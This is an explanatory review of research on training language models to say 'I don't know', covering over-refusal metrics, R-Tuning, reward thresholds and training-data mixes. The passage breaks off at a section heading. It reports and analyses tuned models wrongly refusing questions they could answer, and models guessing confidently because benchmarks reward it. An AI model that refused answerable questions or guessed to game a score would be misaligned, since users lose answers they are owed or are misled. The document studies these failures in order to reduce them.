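# Training language models not to refuse questions they can answer

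## What is a wrongful refusal, and how do models learn it?

Large language models answer factual questions using what they learned from their training text, and that knowledge is patchy. A politician's birthplace may appear in the text a thousand times, once, or never, but by default the model tends to give a fluent answer in each case. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination. Since late 2023, one popular remedy has been to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. This makes wrong answers rarer, but it also causes wrongful refusals, in which the tuned model declines questions that it would have answered correctly.

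The side effect has several names. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls it over-refusal, while *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) scores it as over-conservativeness. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) classes it as "I don't know I know". Many papers also call refusal "abstention".

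Researchers have mostly studied safety refusals, where a model declines a harmful request, separately from refusals based on a lack of knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two inside six models and found a shared internal signal for refusing. Separate signals for the two grounds emerged mainly in the upper layers.

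### Correct, wrong, refused

A reply to a factual question is correct, wrong or a refusal. The correct rate, the wrong rate (called the hallucination rate in these studies) and the refused rate are the percentages of test questions that get each kind of reply, so they add up to 100%. Any method for training or undoing refusals can be evaluated using these three rates, but leaving one out is risky.

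The usual shortcut is to report accuracy only over the questions the model answered. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. After tuning, it gets 20 right and 5 wrong, and refuses 75. Its accuracy over answered questions rises from 50% to 80%, even though it gives 30 fewer correct answers.

Even the three rates are net totals, since they leave open which questions changed sides. Yang and colleagues therefore sort every question twice, by its outcome before tuning and by its outcome after. Their over-conservativeness score is

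(questions correct before and refused after) ÷ (all questions correct before).

This is the most direct measure of wrongful refusal, but it needs question-by-question records, and most papers print only the totals.

The sorting depends on the grader. Yang and colleagues detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm not able to", then check by text matching and with ChatGPT whether the reply contains the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues rely on text matching, which agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and a little over 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the grader. Because the grading methods differ, small differences between papers mean little, and it is safer to compare results within one paper.

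### Refusal-aware tuning, as first practised

The basic recipe comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). Nearly every later method either modifies it or uses it as a baseline.

The method starts from an ordinary set of questions with reference answers. The untuned model answers each question once. If its reply matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set; otherwise, it goes into an "uncertain" set. The researchers keep the reference answers for the certain questions and replace those for the uncertain ones with expressions of ignorance from a list of 16, such as "It is impossible to know". They then mix the two sets and fine-tune the model on the mixture in the standard way, adjusting its parameters to make the target replies more probable.

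Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a question it had failed before tuning, the refusal-tuned model replied that the birthplace is not known. A model that Zhang and colleagues had tuned on reference answers alone replied New York (the answer is Miami).

Zhang and colleagues' main method kept every reference answer and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so that the model would answer and also say whether it was sure. They did not recommend replacing the answer, a variant they tested in an appendix and criticised for throwing away useful labels. Later papers adopted the variant anyway, and it is what they usually mean by refusal-aware tuning.

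Zhang and colleagues report the variant's accuracy on the questions it answered and the share of questions it answered, which are enough to calculate the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions about things like a person's citizenship, the tuned version of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, answered 44.0% of the test questions and got 87.1% of those right. That makes 38.3% correct, 5.7% wrong and 56.0% refused. The untuned model got 41.5% right and the rest wrong. Tuning cut wrong answers by more than fifty percentage points and correct answers by about three, which looks like a good trade.

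How good this trade-off looks depends on the baseline, though. The same model, fine-tuned on the same questions with every reference answer left in place, got 66.5% correct, 28 points more than the refusing model.

Wrongful refusals can also be calculated, because Zhang and colleagues report the untuned model's accuracy on the questions that the tuned model answers. For LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, that accuracy is 78.5%. The untuned model gets 41.5% of all the questions right, made up of 34.5% that the tuned model also answers and 7.0% that it refuses. The tuned model therefore refuses about one in six of the questions that the untuned model got right. On ParaRel questions from subject areas absent from the tuning data, the untuned model gets 34.5% right, and the tuned model refuses about four in ten of those (13.7% of all the questions in this set).

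### How many correct answers disappear

Zhu and colleagues' paper contains the most quoted figures for the loss, with correct answers falling from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. They credit these figures to Cheng and colleagues, whose results table lists them for the open model Llama-2-7b-chat. But the "before" figures in that table are not the model's accuracy.

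Cheng and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and counted the model as knowing the answer only if all ten were correct. The 45.05% is the share of test questions that met this standard. The 28.57% is the ordinary correct rate after tuning, and by the paper's breakdown, at least 2.8 points of it come from questions that had not met the standard. The drop from 45.05% to 28.57% therefore compares two different quantities, and it probably understates the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model answered 54.0% of the same TriviaQA questions correctly before any tuning, though they used a different prompt and grader.

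Cheng and colleagues' experiment firmly establishes the number of wrongful refusals. After tuning, the model answered 28.57% of the questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly, and it refused the other 65.43%. Of those 65.43 percentage points, 46.19 were questions the original model had answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts, and 19.24 were questions it had answered correctly every time. The tuned model therefore refused about 43% of all the questions that the original had consistently answered correctly. Wrongful refusals became less common with scale, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 still wrongly refused 10.78% of all questions after the same tuning.

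Zhu and colleagues' own runs are the better source for losses measured between comparable quantities, and Gao and colleagues have since repeated those runs on newer models. Each cell below gives the correct, wrong and refused rates in percent.

| Study and model | Test set | Before tuning | After refusal-aware tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 |
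| | Natural Questions | 29.3 / 70.7 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 |
| | Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0.0 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 |
| | Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 / 17.0 | 35.4 / 4.5 / 60.1 |
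| | Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 |

In every row, wrong answers fall sharply, and correct answers fall by between 12 and 24 points. The tradeoff tends to be worse for stronger starting models. Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA loses 12.7 points of correct answers and 27.7 points of wrong ones, whereas Llama-3-8B loses 21.4 and 20.0. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that is usually right has fewer errors to remove and more correct answers to lose.

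Gao and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test very unlike the open questions used for tuning. The untuned model got 81.7% of the questions right, while the tuned model refused 87.8% and got 10.3% right. Since the tuned model answered only 12.2% of the questions, it must have refused at least 69.5% of the test's questions that the untuned model got right.

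Some of the lost accuracy may not come from the "I don't know" labels, because any fine-tuning can damage what a model knows. As a control, Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on unmodified reference answers, and its correct rate on Natural Questions fell from 29.3% to 18.3%, close to the refusal-tuned model's 16.2%. This control is hard to interpret because 31.5% of its replies were counted as neither correct nor wrong, which would make them refusals even though the tuning data contained none. Gao and colleagues have a cleaner control, a Llama-3.1-8B tuned without refusal labels. It kept its accuracy (40.0% on Natural Questions, 70.2% on TriviaQA) and refused nothing, so in their runs the loss comes from the refusal labels.

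Models can also refuse wrongly without tuning. When Zhu and colleagues prompted the untuned Llama-2-7B to say so if it did not know an answer, its correct rate on TriviaQA fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and its wrong rate from 46.0% to 21.7%. Refusal-aware tuning gave a higher correct rate and a lower wrong rate than the prompt did, so the method, though crude, does teach the model something about which questions to skip.

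### How a single try produces bad labels

The weakness of the original recipe is that the model answers each training question only once. A model is rarely always right or always wrong about a fact. If it is asked the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in generation, it may answer correctly four times.

If the one recorded reply is such a random draw, a question that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 60% chance of landing in the uncertain set. Of 1,000 such questions, about 600 receive "I don't know" as their target and 400 keep their answers, and only chance determines which questions go in each group. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time still has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label.

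Now consider what training does with the 1,000 questions. Let x be the probability of refusing that the tuned model assigns to questions of this kind. If it has no way to tell the 600 from the 400, the average loss from the choice between refusing and answering is

−[0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x)],

and this is smallest at x = 0.6. So a perfectly trained model leans 60% towards refusing. At test time most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable continuation, and a 60% leaning becomes a refusal every time. The model now declines all 1,000 questions. With sampled replies it used to get about 400 of them right.

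The true loss may be larger. If the model's wrong replies are spread across many names, the right answer is still its most likely reply at 40%, so greedy decoding before tuning would have produced it on every one of these questions.

Whether refusing at 40% is a mistake depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. But the labeling and decoding determine that tradeoff, and nobody running the recipe chose it.

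Judging what a model knows from one try can also overestimate its knowledge. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and the recipe labels those lucky guesses as certain knowledge. This was a problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, where the untuned LLaMA-7B scored 26.8%, barely above chance. After tuning on replaced answers, the model refused 90.4% of the test questions and got 4.4% right. Most of the 22 points of correct answers it lost were probably guesses.

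Cheng and colleagues showed how much the labels alone can change behaviour by tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from other models. With "I don't know" targets based on what Mistral-7B could answer, wrongful refusals rose from 19.24% to 27.68% of all questions, and correct answers fell from 28.57% to 18.35%. With labels from Baichuan2-7B, wrongful refusals reached 36.37% and correct answers fell to 8.85%. Both sets of labels contained more refusals than Llama's own, which explains part of the damage. Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal partly to conflicting labels on similar questions, which one-try labeling produces.

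### What "can answer" means

A refusal is wrongful only if the model could have answered, and the papers define "could have answered" in substantively different ways. The table below gives the binomial probability that each rule classes a question as answerable when a sampled reply is right 10%, 40%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Rule | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
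| Right in at least half of ten samples | 0.2% | 36.7% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| Right in all ten samples | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| Right at least once in ten samples | 65.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the 40% column, the same question is almost never answerable under one rule and almost always answerable under another, so a model that refuses it is either right or wrongly refusing, depending on the rule.

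Zhang and colleagues' original R-Tuning recipe counts a question as one the model can answer if the model gets it right on one try before tuning. Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score applies the same test in evaluation, comparing one reply before tuning with one reply after. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and they mark the half of the questions with the most scattered replies as "unsure". This version measures consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. It also marks 50% of questions as unsure, whatever the model knows.

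Most of the supervised methods that followed count a question as known if the model answers it correctly in a set share of samples. Yang and colleagues use this rule, as do Zhu and colleagues, who take ten samples on open questions. Cheng and colleagues require ten correct answers out of ten, so their figure of 19.24% for wrongful refusals is a minimum, since a lower threshold would also count some of the other refusals in their experiment as wrongful.

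Yang and colleagues also tested a labeling scheme with no threshold, in which each sampled reply becomes its own training example. A question with nine correct replies and one wrong one enters the data ten times, nine times with an answer and once with a refusal. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also uses no threshold. It defines a model's capability on a question as its expected accuracy over all possible replies and asks the model to state that number as its confidence.

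Recent reinforcement-learning methods, which reward or penalize the model's replies instead of giving it target texts to copy, tend to count far more questions as answerable. Gao and colleagues call a question solvable if at least one reply in the group sampled during training is correct, and *REIN* (2026) uses the same rule. These methods repeat the test during training, so it tracks the model's changing abilities, while the older labels reflect only its abilities at the start. The result also depends on the size of the group, as *REIN* acknowledges. A question with a 10% chance of a correct reply passes 34% of the time with four samples and 81% of the time with sixteen. On four-option questions, a model guessing blindly would pass 94% of the time with ten samples. Gao and colleagues train on open-ended questions, where blind guesses rarely succeed. *TruthRL* (2025), another reinforcement-learning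 method, doesn't need to define which questions are solvable because it gives every refusal the same neutral reward.

Some test sets count a question as answerable if it has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. Zhang and colleagues used questions with false premises (why mice can catch cats) and questions about invented creatures (the lifespan of a "Leogoteo"), and Cheng and colleagues used ALCUNA, a benchmark of made-up entities. Refusing is always correct on these questions, so a model can score well by refusing everything. On ALCUNA, a prompt alone got Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse 91.67% of the questions, and refusal-aware tuning raised that to 98.01%. Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-13B, trained with replaced answers, refused 99.07% of the false-premise questions, but the same training method also led it to refuse 56% of the ParaRel questions, all of which have answers.

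## When does a reward or penalty make refusing the better choice?

With one try per question and greedy decoding, the tuned model declines questions that it gets right less than half the time. Reinforcement learning lets the trainer choose the cutoff by giving each kind of reply a score, because training makes high-scoring replies more frequent. The scores and the model's chance of being right determine which questions a perfectly trained model would refuse.

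### The answering threshold

Let c be the reward for a correct answer, a the reward for a refusal (an abstention) and w the reward for a wrong answer, with c greater than w. Suppose the model has a chance p of getting a particular question right. If it answers, its average reward is

pc + (1 − p)w,

and if it refuses, it gets a every time. Answering pays more when pc + (1 − p)w > a. Subtracting w from both sides gives p(c − w) > a − w, and dividing by c − w gives

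p > (a − w) ÷ (c − w).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. The model doesn't need to do this calculation. If it sometimes answers a question and sometimes refuses it, training strengthens whichever behavior gets more reward on average.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study the rule as a training reward and credit the threshold to a later paper by Chow, from 1970. In the form they use, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses some penalty t. The threshold is then

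t ÷ (1 + t),

so a penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the three rewards. Adding the same number to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. A penalty for errors is therefore interchangeable with partial credit for refusals, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Scores of 1, 0 and −3 for correct, refused and wrong replies give the same threshold as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0, where the threshold equals the credit for refusing.

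Many training rewards set c to +1 and w to −1, so the threshold is (1 + a) ÷ 2. The last column of the table below is for a question the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, so answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.

| Reward for refusing | Answering threshold | Wrong answers per correct answer at the threshold | Better choice at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% | one third | refuse |
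| 0 | 50% | one | refuse |
| −0.5 | 25% | three | answer |
| −1 | 0% | no limit | answer |

The third column shows how many wrong answers the trainer accepts for each correct one. With a refusal reward of −0.5, the model should answer even if it will give nearly three wrong answers per correct one.

Label rules in supervised tuning also imply a threshold for refusing. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule, a question the model gets right with probability p keeps its answer with probability p¹⁰, which is above one half only if p is above 93%. If the tuned model can't tell which of the questions at a given p passed, it will refuse every question below 93% under greedy decoding. A reward with the same threshold would give 1 point for each correct answer and subtract about 14 for each wrong one. Few people would choose that penalty for trivia questions, and the high threshold helps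 explain why the tuned model refused so much.

### When a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer

If a equals w, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes answering the better choice. At p = 0, answering and refusing tie. If a is lower than w, answering is better even when the model is certain to be wrong.

One run in *TruthRL* used a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. With a prompt alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, and refused 14.8%, averaged over four question sets. After training with this reward, it answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% incorrectly, and refused none.

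Ordinary test scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove them. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading a refusal is never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A refusal always scores 0, but at least one of the finitely many plausible answers has some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more than 0 on average.

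To find out how common such grading is, the same researchers examined ten tests that appear on influential leaderboards or are leaderboards themselves. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. It is told to give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply that may contain factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4.

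The link between test scores and model behavior is less certain than the proof. Developers use the scores to choose between models, training data and methods, even if they don't train on the tests, and Kalai and colleagues think this selection favors guessing. They support this claim with the survey, not a training experiment.

The 2026 paper illustrates how the selection would work. The researchers added a check to four leading models, in which the model answers each question twice and refuses if it judges that its two answers disagree. They ran the models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Their scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5 went from about 49% correct, 44% wrong and 7% refused to 42% correct, 14% wrong and 44% refused. The check removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers and 7 of correct ones. This lowers the model's accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point,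 its score rises from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who ranks them by accuracy would drop the check.

### Stating the penalty

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to write the scoring into the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For any threshold T, the matching penalty is T ÷ (1 − T), which is Chow's formula turned around. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. The 2026 paper uses 3.)

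Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the penalty explicitly, since developers focus less on specialist hallucination tests. If the penalty is unstated, a model that refuses often and one that rarely refuses can each be best under some scoring, and nobody can say which is right. If it is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold by refusing more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check for it by comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers at several stated thresholds.

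In the 2026 paper, the researchers tested the idea with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models refused more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 the scoring rule raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18, without any check on its answers. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The models still answered far too many questions that they were likely to get wrong.

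Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is also limited in practice because users rarely state a confidence threshold. Without one, the model falls back on whatever threshold it learned in training.

### Does punishing refusal bring the guessing back?

If a model refuses too much when refusals get a neutral score, making that score negative can reduce refusals, but it also moves the grading gradually back toward right-or-wrong grading. Each reduction in the refusal score a moves the threshold closer to zero, and when a reaches w the model should always guess.

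A flat penalty, meaning one that is the same for every refusal, can make answering the better choice even on questions the model would usually get wrong. Suppose a model currently refuses 200 questions, and would get 100 of them right 80% of the time and the other 100 right 30% of the time. If a correct answer earns c = +1, a wrong answer w = −1 and a refusal −0.5, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 25%, so it should answer all 200. It would get 80 right and 20 wrong in the easier half, as the trainer wanted, but 30 right and 70 wrong in the harder half. With a refusal reward of 0, the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer the easier half and refuse the harder half.

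A penalty for refusing can be useful even though a neutral reward already favors answering at p = 80%. One reason is that training can miss the threshold, and Che and colleagues show that it can even drift towards refusing everything. A penalty also widens the gap between the two choices, which gives training a stronger push towards answering. At p = 80%, answering earns 0.6 on average, which is 0.6 more than refusing when refusals score 0 and 1.6 more when they score −1.

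Penalizing refusals only on questions the model is likely to answer correctly would meet the objection. In the example, a penalty of −1 for refusing a question in the easier half and 0 for refusing one in the harder half would give 80 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 100 refusals. But it is hard to tell which half a question belongs to.

### Penalties that depend on the question

A conditional refusal penalty needs a test of whether the question is answerable. The trainer knows the result, but the model is given only the question, so its choice to answer or refuse must depend on how likely the question is to pass the test.

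Let q be that likelihood, as the model's own internal signals reflect it. Let a₁ be the reward for refusing a question that passes the test and a₀ the reward for refusing one that fails. A refusal then earns

qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀

on average, which takes the place of a in the earlier rule. Answering pays when

p > (qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀ − w) ÷ (c − w).

If a₁ and a₀ are equal, q drops out and the flat rule returns.

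Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, a refusal of an answerable question −1 and any other refusal 0. Answering is then the better choice when p, the chance of answering correctly, is above (1 − q) ÷ 2, where q is the chance that the question is answerable. If p = 30% and q = 60%, the threshold is 20%. Answering scores −0.4 on average and refusing scores −0.6, so the model should answer even though it will probably be wrong. If q were only 20%, the threshold would be 40% and refusing would score −0.2 on average, so the model should refuse.

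In practice, q depends on p and on how strict the test is. The definitions of "can answer" in Section 1 each give a different q for the same p. The table below shows, for each definition, the value of p above which answering is the better choice, using the rewards from the example. Under the one-try rule, q equals p, so the threshold is the solution of p = (1 − p) ÷ 2, which is one third. The other rows use the binomial probability of passing as q.

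| A question counts as answerable if the model is | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| right in all ten samples | 50% |
| right in at least half of ten samples | 36% |
| right on one try | 33% |
| right at least once in ten samples | 13% |

With the strictest test, the penalty rarely applies to questions the model gets right about 50% of the time, so the threshold doesn't move. The only effect is that the model loses more by refusing questions it knows well. With the most lenient test, the threshold is lower than under a flat refusal reward of −0.5. The penalty favors answering even a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, which means nearly seven wrong answers for each correct one.

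Making a refusal penalty conditional on whether the model can answer protects against guessing only as well as the test for that condition. Recent reinforcement-learning methods tend to require at least one correct sample, which is the rule that protects least. Their exact thresholds depend on the group size and on the other rewards. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a smoother alternative, a refusal reward that falls steadily as the model's success rate rises and leaves the threshold at 50%.

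The table assumes that every sampled reply attempts an answer. If the trainer applies the test to replies sampled during training, some of them may be refusals. A group made up only of refusals contains no correct reply, so the question fails the test and the trainer doesn't penalize the refusals. The penalty can therefore miss questions that the model already refuses every time. Testing the questions before training avoids this, though the labels then go out of date.

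### What the rewards can't set

Chow's rule assumes that the decision-maker knows p, but a language model has at best a rough internal signal of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that, in pattern recognition, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are estimated with error.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 50 correctly and a 10% chance on each of the rest. If its internal signal separates the two groups, any threshold between 10% and 90% makes it answer the first 50 and refuse the others, for an average of 45 correct, 5 wrong and 50 refused. If the signal is useless, the model estimates a 50% chance on every question. It then answers everything when the threshold is below 50%, getting an average of 50 correct and 50 wrong, and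 refuses everything when the threshold is above 50%. Changing the rewards only switches it between these two outcomes, so no choice of rewards can make it match the 45 correct and 5 wrong of the first case.

If the signal and the model's knowledge stay the same, lowering the threshold recovers correct answers only by accepting more wrong ones. A better signal can reduce both wrongful refusals and wrong answers. In the GPT-5 experiment, checking two answers against each other removed more than four wrong answers for every correct one lost, without teaching the model any facts.

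Training with rewards can also improve the model's ability to tell which questions it can answer. Refusing earns less than answering on questions the model usually gets right and more on questions it usually gets wrong, so to earn the most on both, the model has to use whatever features distinguish them. The size of the refusal reward sets the cutoff between answering and refusing once the model can tell the questions apart, but it doesn't supply the features needed to do so.

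The remaining quantity, p, goes up when training teaches the model a fact or gets it to make better use of what it already knows. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the latter. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. V3 should have refused the question, but R1 could answer it, and no refusal reward was involved.

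Rewarding correct answers can raise p in a similar way, by making the model give an occasional correct reply more often. This only works if the correct reply appears in the samples. Some questions are impossible for any model to answer, because nobody recorded the answer or none exists, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes from this that accuracy will never reach 100%. A model therefore needs a threshold however much it learns.

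A rise in correct answers after training can come from any of these three changes, and we often can't tell which from the overall rates. For example, the two-way reward in *TruthRL* raised correct answers by 4.6 points. The whole rise could have come from the 14.8% of questions that the model used to refuse, if it got about 31% of them right. Part of it could also have come from better answers to questions that the model was already attempting.

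## Does adding answerable questions to the training data restore lost answers?

Supervised tuning has no rewards to adjust, but the trainer can still choose how many training questions keep their answers and how many are relabeled "I don't know". The original recipe uses whatever split the labeling produces. If the model gets most of the training questions wrong, most of the target replies are "I don't know", and the tuned model tends to refuse whenever it is in doubt. One fix is to add questions that keep their answers or drop some of the relabeled ones.

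### How the mix moves the cutoff

The calculation below is an idealization and comes from none of the papers. Suppose the model always gets some training questions right (the known ones) and always gets the rest wrong, and the trainer relabels the rest. The model's internal signals give it some evidence about which kind of question it faces. After perfect training, its odds of answering match the training data:

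odds of answering = (known questions ÷ relabeled questions) × (chance of this evidence on a known question ÷ chance of it on an unknown one).

With greedy decoding, the model answers when these odds are above one. If the data contain one known question for every four relabeled ones, the model answers only when the evidence is more than four times as likely on a known question as on an unknown one. With an even mix, the evidence only has to be more likely on a known question.

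Suppose the evidence is a single signal that appears on 90% of known questions and 30% of unknown ones. The table shows what the tuned model does on a test where half the questions are known.

| Known to relabeled questions in training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 1 | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| 8 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With 1,000 known questions and 4,000 relabeled "I don't know", the signal appears on 900 of the known questions and 1,200 of the relabeled ones. The model refuses everything because "I don't know" is the more common target even when the signal is present. With 1,000 of each, the signal appears on 900 known and 300 relabeled questions, so the model answers whenever the signal is present. With eight known questions for every relabeled one, known questions are more common even when the signal is absent, so the model never refuses.

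Any ratio of answerable to unanswerable training questions between one to three and seven to one gives the same result as the middle row. The ratio only moves the cutoff for answering, much as the penalty does in Chow's rule. If real questions split evenly between the two kinds, a model trained at one to four answers only when its chance of being right is above 80%, which is also the cutoff for a penalty of 4 per wrong answer.

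Real training probably suppresses more answers than this. "I don't know" is one fixed reply, so under greedy decoding the model gives it whenever it is more probable than any single answer, even if the answers are more probable in total. Suppose 30% of the questions that look alike to the model are paired with a refusal in training, and the model spreads the other 70% of its probability over ten names at 7% each. It will refuse all of these questions, although most of them kept their answers in training.

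### Experiments that changed the mix

Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. By that rule, 45% of the TriviaQA test questions were known and 55% unknown. If the training questions split the same way, evidence only about 1.2 times likelier on a known question than on an unknown one was enough to justify answering. The tuned Llama-2-7b-chat still refused about 43% of the questions it had always answered correctly, so a lopsided mix can't be the main cause of these refusals. Natural Questions would have given a more lopsided mix, with about three unknown questions for each known one under the same rule.

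The borrowed-label experiment in the same paper comes close to a test of the mix, because the borrowed labels contained more refusals.

| Labels made for | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 65.4% |

From the first row to the last, correct answers rise by 19.7 points and wrong answers by 4.3, which is a good trade-off. But only the last row uses labels that match what the model knows. Those labels give the model a better signal to learn from, so the trade-off would probably be worse if only the mix of questions had changed.

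Cheng and colleagues also varied how many of the ten sampled replies had to be correct for a question to count as known, from one to all ten, and tuned a model on each set of labels. A stricter rule put more "I don't know" targets in the data. As the rule tightened, correct answers fell, but refusals of unknown questions rose enough to increase the sum of the two, which they call the truthful rate. Part of that increase may be automatic, because a stricter rule also counts more refusals as justified. Changing the rule changes which questions have refusals as targets as well as how many do, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the mix either.

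One of their variants lets users adjust the balance of answers and refusals after training. They merged the ten sets of labels, added an eleventh in which every target was a refusal, and put a "confidence level" between 0 and 1 in front of each question. Setting a higher level produces more answers and fewer refusals. Across settings, this model's correct rate was close to that of the separately tuned models, and its truthful rate was consistently higher. At the strictest rule it answered 27.4% of TriviaQA correctly, against 28.6% for the ordinary tuned model, so its gain in truthful rate there came entirely from refusing unknown questions.

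When they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the version with the lowest loss on held-out data tended to refuse many known questions, so they kept the version from the last round of training instead. They suspect the original model's earlier safety and helpfulness training was the cause. The loss was a poor guide to wrongful refusals here, which matters to anyone tuning the mix.

### When the questions themselves have no answer

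In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) studied a different kind of refusal. Their unanswerable questions are clear, but no model could answer them because they lack a needed fact or contain a false premise. Answerable questions have an answer, whether or not the model knows it. They first tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and split about evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions.

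They report accuracy and refusals on answerable questions, and the wrong rates below are the remainder.

| Training | Correct (answerable) | Wrong (answerable) | Refused (answerable) | Refused (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Supervised, about even mix | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
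| Supervised, larger set | 47.1% | 28.8% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The even mix raised correct answers by 6.6 points and slightly reduced refusals of answerable questions, though the worked solutions from DeepSeek-V3 may have helped as much as the balance did. The larger supervised set added more of these solutions, covering the mathematics questions that the researchers also used for reinforcement learning. It produced the most refusals in both columns and lowered correct answers by 8.3 points compared with the smaller set. Liang and colleagues don't state its ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions, so this result shows that more data of this kind can hurt, but not which ratio caused the drop.

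The reinforcement-learning stage used about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions, with a reward that penalizes refusals of answerable ones. The most extreme change to this mix, leaving out the unanswerable questions, raised the correct rate from 57.2% to 67.5% and the wrong rate from 22.4% to 32.0%, so the model gained almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. It also attempted 95.6% of unanswerable questions, compared with 31.9% for the full version.

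The mix of answerable and unanswerable examples mattered even without training. With five worked examples in the prompt, one unanswerable example was enough to trigger refusals, and the best balance came from one unanswerable and four answerable examples.

### Adding a few unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning

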